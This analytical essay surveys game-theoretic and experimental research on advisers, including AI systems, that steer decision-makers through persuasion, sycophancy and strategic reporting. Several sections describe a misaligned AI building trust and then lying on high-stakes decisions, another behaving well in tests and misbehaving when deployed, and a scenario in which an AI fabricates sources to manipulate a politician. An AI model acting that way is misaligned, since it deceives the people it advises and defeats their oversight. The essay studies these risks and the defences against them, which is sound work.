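Predicting the decision-maker's reasoning matters only if it reveals something her strategy leaves open, such as the result of a coin toss, and then it can hurt the adviser. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, when the think tank recommends reform 2, the lawmaker in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pass it. A think tank that could foresee the toss would recommend reform 2 when the lawmaker was going to pass it and reform 1 otherwise. Its advice would then depend on the toss rather than on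 which reform is good. The lawmaker would ignore the advice and keep the status quo, and the think tank's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

An adviser gains much more from predicting how a decision-maker reasons when the decision-maker does not update by Bayes' rule. The size of the difference depends on how much the adviser could influence a decision-maker who does.

### The limit on persuading a Bayesian

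*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an adviser that chooses in advance how to investigate and must then report the result truthfully. In the paper's example, a judge initially puts the probability that a defendant is guilty at 0.3 and will convict if it is at least 0.5 after the report. The prosecutor starts with the same belief and wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

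A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. After that report, the judge's probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac37}=\frac12,$$

which is just enough. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

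No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60 percent of the time. Her possible final beliefs must average to her prior of 0.3, since otherwise she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she convicts with probability $p$, and only when her belief is at least 0.5, then $0.5p$ can't exceed 0.3, so $p$ is at most 0.6. In general, the chance of raising a Bayesian's belief to a threshold above her prior is at most the prior divided by that threshold. A judge with the same prior who required 90 percent certainty would convict at most a third of the time.

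The judge loses nothing by listening, since she is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be if she always acquitted. If the prosecutor could only make claims, without binding itself to a method, it would allege guilt every time and she would never convict.

A judge who takes reports at face value convicts every time and is right only 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can exploit her knowing only that she is credulous, but needs to know the Bayesian judge's prior exactly to persuade her. If her prior were 0.29, the same investigation would raise her belief in guilt to only 48.8 percent, and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge and must find an investigation that works even under unfavorable priors.

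### A listener who may be credulous

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) and Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) model an adviser that is unsure whether its listener is credulous. The listener takes messages at face value with probability $q$ and otherwise reasons correctly. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, shows that the chance of a credulous listener affects the adviser exactly as a direct cost of lying would, with weight $q/(1-q)$. For example, a large exaggeration might suit the planner if the commander discounts it, but it would push a credulous commander past even the share the planner wants.

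To see how this works, suppose the amount a sector may need has no upper limit. The planner adds $c$ to every report, and a sophisticated commander subtracts $c$. At state $s$, a planner that reports $m$ expects to lose

$$(1-q)(m-c-s-b)^2+q(m-s-b)^2,$$

so its best report is $m=s+b+(1-q)c$. This equals $s+c$, as she expects, only if $c=b/q$.

| Chance $q$ that she is credulous | Planner adds | Her loss if credulous | Her loss if sophisticated | Planner's expected loss |
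|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.0144 | (never) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.2304 | 0 | 0.0432 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.4400 | 0 | 0.1296 |

The rarer credulous commanders are, the more the planner exaggerates and the more each credulous commander loses. Because the planner can't rule out that she is credulous, a sophisticated commander learns the exact share, which she could never do in the standard model.

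When there is a limit to how large a claim can be, the adviser can't keep exaggerating. Kartik shows that the adviser then exaggerates low states in a way that still reveals them exactly, but uses the same highest claims for different high states. In the uniform-quadratic case, if the adviser loses enough by lying, asking for advice can beat delegating however large the conflict of interest. Delegation therefore loses some of its advantage when the adviser has to worry that its claims will be taken too literally.

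If the planner can tell which kind of commander it has, it reports $s+0.12$ to a credulous one, who loses 0.0144. With $q=0.25$, that is a sixteenth of what she would lose if the planner couldn't identify her. A sophisticated commander again gets only the coarse messages of ordinary cheap talk. Prediction therefore helps the planner and the credulous commander but hurts the sophisticated one. The credulous commander benefits because a planner with a small bias aims to mislead her only slightly.

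### How many steps ahead does she think?

When a hostile planner can predict how people reason, it is the credulous who lose. Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) starts with the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and models opponents who reason only a fixed number of steps ahead.

In the earlier choice between defending the north and the south, the decision-maker again gains or loses 1. If she takes no steps of reasoning about the planner, she believes its message. If she takes one, she expects a lie and defends the other side. If she takes two, she thinks the planner has foreseen this, so she believes the message again. A hostile planner that knows whether her number of steps is odd or even can make her defend the wrong side every time. A Bayesian who knew the planner was hostile would lose nothing on average.

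Suppose the planner can't tell commanders apart but knows that 60 percent of them believe messages and 40 percent reverse them. It therefore always lies, and the average commander loses 0.2. If some commanders are fully rational, they will work this out and reverse the message too. Once they make up more than a sixth of all commanders, with the rest still split 60 to 40, always lying would fool fewer than half of the commanders. The planner then has to lie half the time, so even those who believe everything are right half the time. Crawford finds some equilibria in which rational players exploit the others and some in which their presence protects everyone.

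That protection disappears if the planner can identify each commander. It would lie to the believers and tell the truth to those who reverse its messages, so only the rational commanders would avoid being misled.

### A story that fits the facts

An adviser may also change how someone reads evidence they both already have. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a decision-maker like the naive one in Bauch and Foerster's model. She adopts any interpretation that explains past data better than her own.

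Her requirement of a better fit limits how far the adviser can move her. Let $p$ be her prior probability of a heavy attack, and $D$ the probability that her own interpretation gave to the data. A new interpretation gives the data some overall probability $F$, and probability $L$ if a heavy attack is coming. After adopting it, she believes in a heavy attack with probability

$$\frac{pL}{F}\;\le\;\frac{p}{F}\;\le\;\frac{p}{D},$$

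because $L$ can't exceed 1 and she accepts only if $F$ is at least $D$. With a prior of 0.3 and $D=0.6$, the planner can raise her belief to 0.5 at most. If $D$ is 0.3 or less, it can make her certain.

Low values of $D$ are common, because any detailed record is improbable. Suppose that reconnaissance watched a road for ten nights and that traffic was random, with equal odds of being busy or quiet each night. The commander correctly believes this, so under her interpretation the exact sequence she saw has a probability of 1/1,024. The planner tells her that preparation for a heavy attack always produces this sequence and that nothing else does. Under this story the data have a probability of 0.3, about 300 times higher than under her correct interpretation, and she becomes certain of a heavy attack. The planner could have told a similar story about any other sequence, so her belief in a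 heavy attack would rise whatever the data were, which could not happen to a Bayesian.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that someone who has heard the true interpretation can be the most misled, if that interpretation fits the data poorly. They also find that the adviser faces a trade-off, because the more closely an interpretation fits the data, the less it can move beliefs. Competing advisers push each other toward interpretations that fit so well that the data hardly change beliefs. An adviser with several listeners does better if it can send each a private message, because the interpretation that works depends on what the listener already believes. To choose it, the adviser needs to know the listener's prior, her current interpretation and the data she has seen.

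The decision-maker may still gain overall. In an *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect on her payoff into an information part, which is what she would gain by replacing her own interpretation with the true one, and a framing part, which is what she loses by getting the adviser's version instead. If her own interpretation was very poor, the adviser's slanted one may be an improvement.

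### Advice that people want to hear

An AI might also distort its advice without aiming to control the decision. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective combines accuracy with how well off the person feels, so it biases its answers toward what the person would like to be true. People who are unaware of this bias mistake it for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, and they become more polarized.

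Sophisticated people can subtract the predictable tilt, but they still learn less, because the AI also makes its messages respond less to the facts. Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication can make this worse. A simplified example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the commander hopes that a sector needs little, and the sector needs 0.30 more than she hopes. The planner's loss is the squared error in its literal report, plus 0.2 times the squared gap between what she ends up believing and what she hoped. If she takes reports at face value, the planner reports a gap of 0.25. If she knows that it softens bad news and scales its reports back up, softening does less to spare her feelings, so the planner softens further and reports 0.22 (in the more informative of two equilibria). She could still recover the truth from perfectly clear reports, but scaling up a report also scales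 up any rounding or ambiguity in it, which matters more when the report is more muted.

To do this, the AI has to know what the person wants to believe and what they already believe. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion does the most harm when political preferences and prior beliefs differ. Better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. A tester who cannot change the facts can still estimate how strongly an AI's answers respond to them by varying a user's stated preferences and beliefs separately.

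The distortion need not outweigh the information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and favored considerations that supported their initial leanings, but on average its advice still moved their choices away from those leanings, contrary to what most of the surveyed experts had predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

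### How far do language models move people?

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI shifted participants' agreement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate shift.

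To test prediction directly, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to forecast how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one forecast to change opinion most. This increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

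Personal information added even less, 0.43 points on average and no more than 1 with any method. The AI sometimes had a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) with 900 people, GPT-4 with personal information had 81 percent higher odds of persuading people than a human persuader without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the personal information contributed.

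Facts helped models persuade more than knowledge of the person did. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the same kind of instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less persuasive. In their comparison on immigration, four models raised the share of people who supported a policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

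Experts do not match the best models either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders on the same 100-point scale and offered the humans prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
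|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other party had lied. People also gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with the AI, compared with about 7 pence after talking with a canvasser.

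In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate overall, but changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. Telling a model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive, so false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people change their minds.

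Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months after the 2026 conversations. The shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These shifts don't show whether people were worse off, because political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, logic and probability, which have right answers. In one experiment, an assistant first discussed four questions, arguing for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. It then argued against a correct answer that participants had given with 95 percent confidence on average. When participants had learned the right answer after each question, 67 percent gave up their correct answer if the assistant had always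 argued for the right answer before, and 21 percent if it had always argued for the wrong one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

So people respond to evidence about an adviser roughly as a Bayesian would when someone gives it to them, but they did worse at judging motives. In an earlier experiment in the series, the assistant had been told to mislead participants. Participants who knew it was often wrong thought it was about equally likely that it was mistaken and that someone had told it to mislead them.

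### Could a misaligned system be far more persuasive?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should imagine a persuasive AI as their best adviser, not as a salesman. In its example, an AI wants a politician to distrust a longtime aide. The AI has often been right before, including about an infrastructure bill, when the politician regretted ignoring its advice. It mentions a concern about the aide, which a think tank's report and many letters from constituents seem to confirm, but the AI wrote or influenced both. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments. The essay does not claim that an AI could convince people that 1+1=3, and suggests that it probably wouldn't need to.

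The experiments don't settle this. The essay's argument depends on trust built up over time and on control of what else a person reads, and the political experiments gave the AI neither. Each participant had one conversation of about ten minutes with an unfamiliar AI and heard other views afterward. The shifts were large for political persuasion but far from control over anyone's beliefs, and most of them faded within months. The newest models tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and later ones may be more persuasive. Participants failed to notice false claims, which makes the scenario more plausible. However, personal information had only a small effect, which is some evidence against the essay's suggestion that an AI would gain much from knowing its target.

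The essay's best point is that a planner can exploit even a Bayesian commander by lying selectively. Suppose she acts on its claims only when she is at least 90 percent sure of them. If her beliefs about the planner are correct, on average at most one in ten of the claims she acts on will be false. The planner could stay within that limit by telling the truth about a thousand routine matters and lying only about the few decisions that its objective depends on. She could prevent this by trusting it less on those decisions, but she can't identify them without knowing its objective.

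### What can the decision-maker do?

**A decision-maker can benefit from keeping her standard private.** Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know whether the judge requires 50 or 90 percent certainty and thinks the two equally likely. An investigation aimed at 50 percent produces a "guilty" report 60 percent of the time, but the judge convicts on it only if her standard is 50 percent, so the prosecutor expects a 30 percent conviction rate. An investigation aimed at 90 percent reports "guilty" for fewer than one in twenty innocent defendants and produces a conviction a third of the time under either standard, so the prosecutor prefers it. If the judge's standard is 50 percent, the prosecutor's uncertainty about it raises the judge's accuracy from 70 to 97 percent.

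Secrecy has a drawback when the adviser mostly shares the decision-maker's goals. In the running example, a planner that was wrong about the commander's prior doubled her expected loss. Secrecy may also be hard to keep. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53 percent of conversations when it received these signals, compared with 26 percent when it did not. The study is very small, and the chatbot that received the signals was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions may have mattered more than the signals. Still, a commander who guards her files may reveal information through her physical reactions.

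Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who could commit to acquitting unless she was certain of guilt would force the prosecutor to investigate fully. The prosecutor would then convict only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty, and the judge would never be wrong. But if the best available evidence can make her only 80 percent sure, she would have to acquit every guilty defendant. She will also be tempted to break the rule, and a prosecutor that predicts her well will know whether she would. Clipping extreme reports avoids that difficulty, even if a misaligned planner knows the clipping rule.

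Rules set in advance, like the judge's, also need evidence that she can verify. If the prosecutor would make the same allegation in every case, the judge learns nothing from the allegation alone, whatever standard of proof she sets.

**The decision-maker can limit what messages may contain.** A Bayesian who understands the planner's strategy gains nothing from shortening a given message, since she can ignore the excess, but for everyone else the effect is large. Limiting the AI to human length and speed removed its whole advantage over coached debaters. Jones and colleagues found that in the final round, where every change was a mistake, a bare one-line hint changed 17 percent of answers and a conversation changed 42 percent. In the running example, the commander could restrict the planner to the words "low" and "high" without losing any information that the planner's bias allows it to convey.

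A short message can also leave out useful information. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on how much they had learned, and a planner confined to one word can't mention that a bridge is too weak for the commander's tanks. The commander might therefore allow any claim she can check and restrict only interpretations, which are harder to test. For example, she could have the planner state, before the reconnaissance comes in, how likely each possible result would be if a heavy attack were coming and if it were not. In each case, the probabilities of all 1,024 patterns of busy and quiet nights must add up to 1, so the planner can't wait to see the pattern and then claim it was inevitable.

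## Can a good record or a second adviser make up for not knowing the objective?

The cautious rules for taking advice all require an estimate of the probability that the planner is aligned, and the planner's record seems the obvious way to get one. Suppose the commander starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Over the next year the planner makes 1,000 recommendations about patrols, supply runs and other small matters, and all of them turn out well.

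### What a thousand good recommendations are worth

By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by how many times more likely an aligned planner is to produce this record than a misaligned one. Suppose an aligned planner never gives bad advice, and a misaligned one gives bad advice on each small matter with independent probability $r$. A misaligned planner produces a clean record with probability $(1-r)^{1000}$, so her odds become $9/(1-r)^{1000}$.

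| How often a misaligned planner slips | Odds of alignment after 1,000 good recommendations |
|---|---|
| Never | 9 to 1 |
| Once in 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Once in 1,000 | 24 to 1 |
| Once in 100 | about 200,000 to 1 |

So the record is worth either almost nothing or a great deal, depending on a slip rate she doesn't know. More recommendations of the same kind won't settle which. If half of all misaligned planners never slip in small matters, her odds can't rise above 18 to 1 however long the record gets. To reach 1,000 to 1, she would have to believe that fewer than one misaligned planner in a hundred could keep its record clean.

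A misaligned planner may also choose how often it slips. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a decision-maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser opposed to the decision-maker has a reason to do this, because it can exploit its reputation later.

An example with two decisions shows when a good record can make up for not knowing the objective. Before each decision, an attack is equally likely to come from the north or the south. The planner knows which and reports a direction to the commander. She divides her reserve between the two sides and loses the square of the share she sends to the wrong one. The second decision matters $w$ times as much as the first. With probability 0.9, the planner is aligned and tells the truth. Otherwise, it gains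 whatever she loses. After the first attack, she learns whether the first report was true.

The second decision is $w$ times as important as the first. If an opposed planner tells the truth the first time, she still thinks it is aligned with probability 0.9 and sends 90 percent of the reserve where it says the second time. It then lies and gains $0.81w$. If it lies the first time, when she trusts it completely, it gains 1, but she ignores it afterward and it gains only $0.25w$ from the second decision. It does better by waiting to lie when $0.56w>1$, or when $w$ is above about 1.8. Every planner then tells the truth the first time, so she learns nothing from a true first report. If the two decisions are equally important, an opposed planner lies at once, so a true first report proves that the planner is aligned.

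The commander still benefits from listening, on average. She gets perfect advice on the first decision, and on the second her expected loss is $0.09w$ instead of $0.25w$. But she can't use the first decision to find out whether to trust the planner on the second. And if its objective is alien rather than opposed to hers, it might advise her well until it can mislead her on a decision that she considers routine.

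People fall for advisers who build trust by telling the truth and then lie when it matters most. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), a sender reported a fact to a receiver in each of 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five or ten times as much as any other. Some senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the truth. After each round, the receiver found out whether the message had been true. About a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, and they earned more than those who did anything else. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more careful in the fifth round than in earlier rounds.

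Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to a mistaken assumption about when human senders lie. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that they lied half the time in every round. If one sender in five is a machine, a receiver who assumes this will be 80 percent sure of facing a machine after four true messages, and 90 percent sure that the fifth message is true. But if a quarter of the human senders wait until the fifth round to lie and the others have already lied, a fifth message that follows four true ones is false half the time.

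### Aligned advisers who protect their record

An aligned adviser, too, can behave differently once it knows that the decision-maker is keeping a record. Morris (1997), in a working paper that became *Political Correctness* (2001), gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue matches what many racists recommend. Giving that recommendation would improve the current policy but make the policymaker more suspicious and less willing to listen next time, so the social scientist may lie for the policymaker's own good.

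Suppose the need in each sector is either high or low, with even odds, and an aligned planner judges it correctly 95 percent of the time. A biased planner always recommends committing. The commander initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the planner being aligned, and she learns after each recommendation what the sector needed. If the planner recommends committing and is right, that probability falls slightly, to 0.895, because a biased planner would have said the same. If it recommends committing and is wrong, the probability falls to 0.31. If it recommends holding back, the probability rises to 1, even if the advice was wrong, because a biased planner never recommends that. An aligned planner that cares about its future influence therefore has a reason to recommend holding back even when it believes she should commit.

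Morris finds that when the current decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the aligned adviser tells the truth. When it is unimportant enough, the advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. Minor decisions are therefore a poor place to study either kind of adviser, since a misaligned one may behave better, and an aligned one may give worse advice, than it would if more were at stake.

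How an aligned adviser distorts its advice depends on which kind of bad adviser it wants to avoid being mistaken for. If bad advisers are informed and opposed to the decision-maker, with no consistent bias in one direction, telling the truth improves a good adviser's reputation. If bad advisers are honest but poorly informed, a good adviser has a reason to lie only when its information is very surprising, because noisy sources produce surprising reports more often. This hurts the commander, who would most want to hear about an attack that nobody else expected. Likewise, Morris's scientist who observes something radical in the laboratory does better to publish some conservative findings first.

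### Suspicion of both consistency and revision

In these models, the listener interprets the record correctly. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested how people actually react to a series of recommendations. A virtual pot was blue or red, and three of its five balls matched its color. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser guessed the pot's color, which stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds. The adviser was unbiased with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on the treatment. A biased adviser earned money whenever the guesser chose one particular color.

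Guessers who can't draw balls themselves should always follow the latest hint, because it is at least slightly informative and they have nothing else to go on. With human advisers who might be biased, they followed it only about 75 percent of the time. They were less likely to follow a hint that differed from the previous one, and the longer the adviser had repeated a hint, the less likely they were to follow it. When they knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow a hint, but a change from the previous hint still did.

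Someone with independent evidence, such as a commander with her own scouts, can reasonably be suspicious both of advice that never changes and of advice that does. Biased advisers never change their advice in the model, so a long run of identical hints suggests bias. A change suggests an honest adviser, but it also shows that the adviser's evidence is almost evenly balanced, so a few of the commander's own observations may outweigh it. In the experiment, guessers who could draw a ball each round guessed correctly no less often than guessers who faced possibly biased advisers without drawing, and they were better at rejecting wrong hints.

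Guessers followed computer advisers more often than human ones, by about 6 percentage points overall and about 15 points when the adviser was biased. The overall estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and only 58 people faced a computer adviser. Repetition and revision also discouraged guessers less when the adviser was a computer, although revision still had a clear effect when the computer might be biased. But Kamijo and colleagues had told these guessers exactly how the computer chose its hints, including that it made mistakes 10 percent of the time. That disclosure may explain the extra trust, and a commander with an unknown planner doesn't have that information.

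### Tests that look like the real task

A good record on small matters is weak evidence of how the planner will behave on large ones, because it can tell which matters are small. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a principal could learn if an AI couldn't tell a test from the real task. The principal runs the AI through $N$ simulated tasks, erases its memory after each one, and deploys it only if it behaves well every time.

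Suppose a misaligned AI gains 9 by misbehaving on the real task, loses 1 by behaving well on it, and gets nothing if she never deploys it. Every occasion looks the same to it, so it has to behave well with the same probability $p$ on all of them. Its expected payoff is

$$p^N\big(9(1-p)-p\big),$$

which is highest at $p=0.9\,N/(N+1)$. If it always behaved well, it would pass every test but then lose 1 on the real task. It therefore has to take some risk each time. With 10 tests it behaves well 82 percent of the time on each and passes them all 13 percent of the time. With 50 tests it passes them all about once in 500 attempts. A commander who started at 9 to 1 would be at about 4,700 to 1 after 50 clean tests, whereas 1,000 clean recommendations might have left her where she began.

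She can now work out the slip rate from the AI's incentives, but she still needs some idea of how strong those incentives are. If the AI's gain from misbehaving were vastly larger than its loss from behaving well, it would pass 50 tests about 37 percent of the time, and her odds would rise to only 24 to 1. For any given gain, enough tests will almost certainly expose the AI.

Chen and colleagues find a second benefit. A misaligned AI that gets through testing will still behave well some of the time when deployed, because it doesn't know it has been deployed. If the principal can tolerate some bad behavior, she may do better by deploying an AI that passes a large enough share of its tests than by trying to exclude every misaligned one. This works only if she can commit to the rule. Without that commitment, she would deploy any AI that behaved well often enough to be worth having, whatever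 its test results, and the AI would then have no reason to behave well.

The tests require a lot of the principal:

- She can simulate the task convincingly and judge without error whether the AI behaved well.
- She can erase its memory between tests.
- No clue ever tells the AI that it is facing the real task. Weaker clues are harmless if every clue also turns up in tests often enough, since a large number of tests then still exposes a misaligned AI.

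If the AI remembers its earlier tests, the principal can still confuse it by picking the number of tests at random. For example, if she is equally likely to pick each number from 0 to 99, a misaligned AI does best to misbehave on the first occasion, which is real only one time in a hundred. But when she picks 0, she has to deploy an AI she has never tested. If she can't commit to that, tests are useless, because there must be some occasion on which the AI would certainly misbehave, and a principal who distrusts it won't deploy it then.

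The commander could meet these conditions for routing convoys, because she can rerun old cases and score the planner's answers. A major offensive is harder to simulate convincingly, and she often couldn't judge the planner's advice even after a real one. Unless someone can audit the trained model directly for its objective, she will have the most trouble testing its advice on the decisions that matter most.

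### Playing two advisers against each other

She could also ask a second planner who knows the right share $s$. The first planner leans toward commitment by 0.12 and the second by 0.20, and either one alone could tell her only "low" or "high". Suppose she asks both at the same moment and commits the smaller of the two shares they report. If one planner reports the truth, the other can't raise the commitment by exaggerating, and it doesn't want to lower the commitment by understating. Both therefore report $s$ exactly.

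She can use this rule without knowing how large the biases are, but she must know their direction. If the second planner leans 0.12 toward holding back, it reports $s-0.12$ and she commits that amount, so she has delegated the decision to that planner instead of playing the two against each other.

It also matters whether the second adviser hears the first. In *A Model of Expertise*, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) study experts who speak in turn. If the first planner exaggerates a little, the second can now go along with it, and the rule fails. They find that consulting two experts with biases in the same direction is never better than consulting one of them. When the biases are in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and adding a round of rebuttal can get them to reveal the whole truth. Two copies of one planner might behave like experts who speak in turn even if she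 questions them separately, since each could predict what the other will say.

With two sectors, she can get exact answers from two planners even if each would like to mislead her. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Marco Battaglini, 2002) shows how. Suppose planner A wants 0.12 too much in both sectors, while planner B wants 0.12 too much in the first sector and the right amount in the second. She lets A decide how many troops the first sector gets and B decide the total, and the second sector gets the rest. A would like a larger total but can't change it, and because A's bias is the same in both sectors, it has no reason to shift troops from one to the other. It therefore divides them correctly. Once A has set the first sector's amount, B's choice of total affects only the second sector, where B has no bias, so B also tells the truth.

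In general, she relies on each adviser only for the part of the decision that its bias doesn't affect. The size of the biases doesn't matter, but she has to know their directions, and the directions have to differ. If both planners wanted too much in both sectors equally, she could trust them on the division between sectors but not on the total.

If the planners' biases point in almost the same direction, a small mistake about them can remove all her protection. Suppose both planners want 0.12 too much in the first sector and 0.11 too much in the second. She is right about B but thinks A wants 0.12 too much in both, an error of 0.01. She divides the questions between them accordingly, and the planners, who know each other's biases, get exactly the commitments they want, just as if she had delegated to either one.

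### When two advisers agree

A commander who knows neither planner's bias might check whether they agree. Suppose an attack will come along one of twenty routes, each planner is aligned with probability 0.9, and a misaligned planner names a wrong route at random. If their faults are independent and both name route 7, the probability that they are right is above 99.9 percent, because two misaligned planners would rarely pick the same wrong route. If the second planner is a copy of the first, they always agree, so the probability that they are right is still 90 percent.

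Shared evidence has a similar effect even when advisers are honest. In *On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022), two experts each see a signal of 0 or 1, with 1 more likely when the state is higher. One report of 1 raises the decision-maker's estimate of the state from 1/2 to 2/3. A second report of 1 raises it to 3/4 if the signals are independent, but leaves it at 2/3 if they come from the same source.

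Correlation also weakens each expert's incentive to be honest. A biased expert often tells the truth because a lie would move the decision too far, and correlation reduces that risk by giving its report less weight. But Battaggion and Karakoç find that correlated experts can be more useful than independent ones when the decision-maker is very unsure of their biases and the correlation is strong. To take advantage of this, the commander would need to know how closely the planners' information was related.

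### Competition among misaligned advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, offer a way to use several AIs without knowing each one's objective. Each provider first fixes a rule for how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user learns these rules, talks to all the AIs, and then acts. The method requires some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, plus a constant, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's payoff for every action and state.

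For example, a doctor may consult several medical AIs, each of which values good treatment but also favors one company's drugs. If every company has an AI in the market, the favoritism averages out to a constant and leaves the doctor's own objective. The commander's version is a planner that leans 0.12 toward commitment and another that leans 0.12 toward holding back. The average of their losses is

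$$\frac{(a-s-0.12)^2+(a-s+0.12)^2}{2}=(a-s)^2+0.0144,$$

which is her loss plus a constant, so $\varepsilon=0$.

Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user then does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. Assume that a fully helpful AI could tell her the best action. If any one of the AIs switched to being fully helpful, she would take that action. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so each one's expected payoff is at least as high as it would be if she took the best action. The same is true of the weighted average of their payoffs. Her own payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of that average both in equilibrium and when she takes the best action, so she is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with a fully helpful AI.

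This result only requires the AIs' objectives to surround her own. She doesn't need to know which AI has which objective, or what the weights are, as she would under the rules for playing two experts against each other. Planners that lean 0.12 and 0.20 toward commitment don't surround her objective, because every weighted average of the two also leans toward commitment. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is then about 0.2, and a guarantee of losing at most 0.4 is useless to someone who expects to lose 0.0833 by acting alone. No number of advisers that don't care about the state can meet the condition, since an average of their payoffs doesn't depend on the state either.

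Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise by chance. Suppose each developer aims for the user's objective but misses by a random error, and these errors are independent and average to zero. With enough AIs, a simple average of their objectives will then be close to the user's. If the commander distinguishes 101 possible shares and 101 possible states, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, their formula shows that about 2,900 planners are enough to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05 with 99 percent probability, though fewer may be enough in practice.

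But planners trained alike probably don't err independently. If their developers used the same battle reports and scoring methods, the planners share some errors, and adding more planners doesn't average those away. Suppose every planner has a shared lean of 0.12 toward commitment, plus its own normally distributed lean. The commander needs at least one planner whose total lean is away from commitment. If the individual leans have a standard deviation of 0.05, about one planner in 120 meets that condition. If it is 0.02, only about one in a billion does. If she has to decide more than one quantity, she needs planners that err in opposite directions on all of them.

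The experiments by Collina and colleagues give some support to both sides. They reworded one prompt 100 times to make 100 AI raters, then compared the raters' scores for films with people's average ratings. The best weighted mix had a squared error more than 70 percent lower than the best single rater's. But the simple average of all the raters did worse than the best one, which would be surprising if their errors were independent and centered on the human ratings. The raters evidently shared a good deal of error, and only carefully chosen weights could correct for some of it. Because the experiments compare ratings, they test whether a mix of objectives can come close to a person's, but not whether AIs would compete as the theorem requires.

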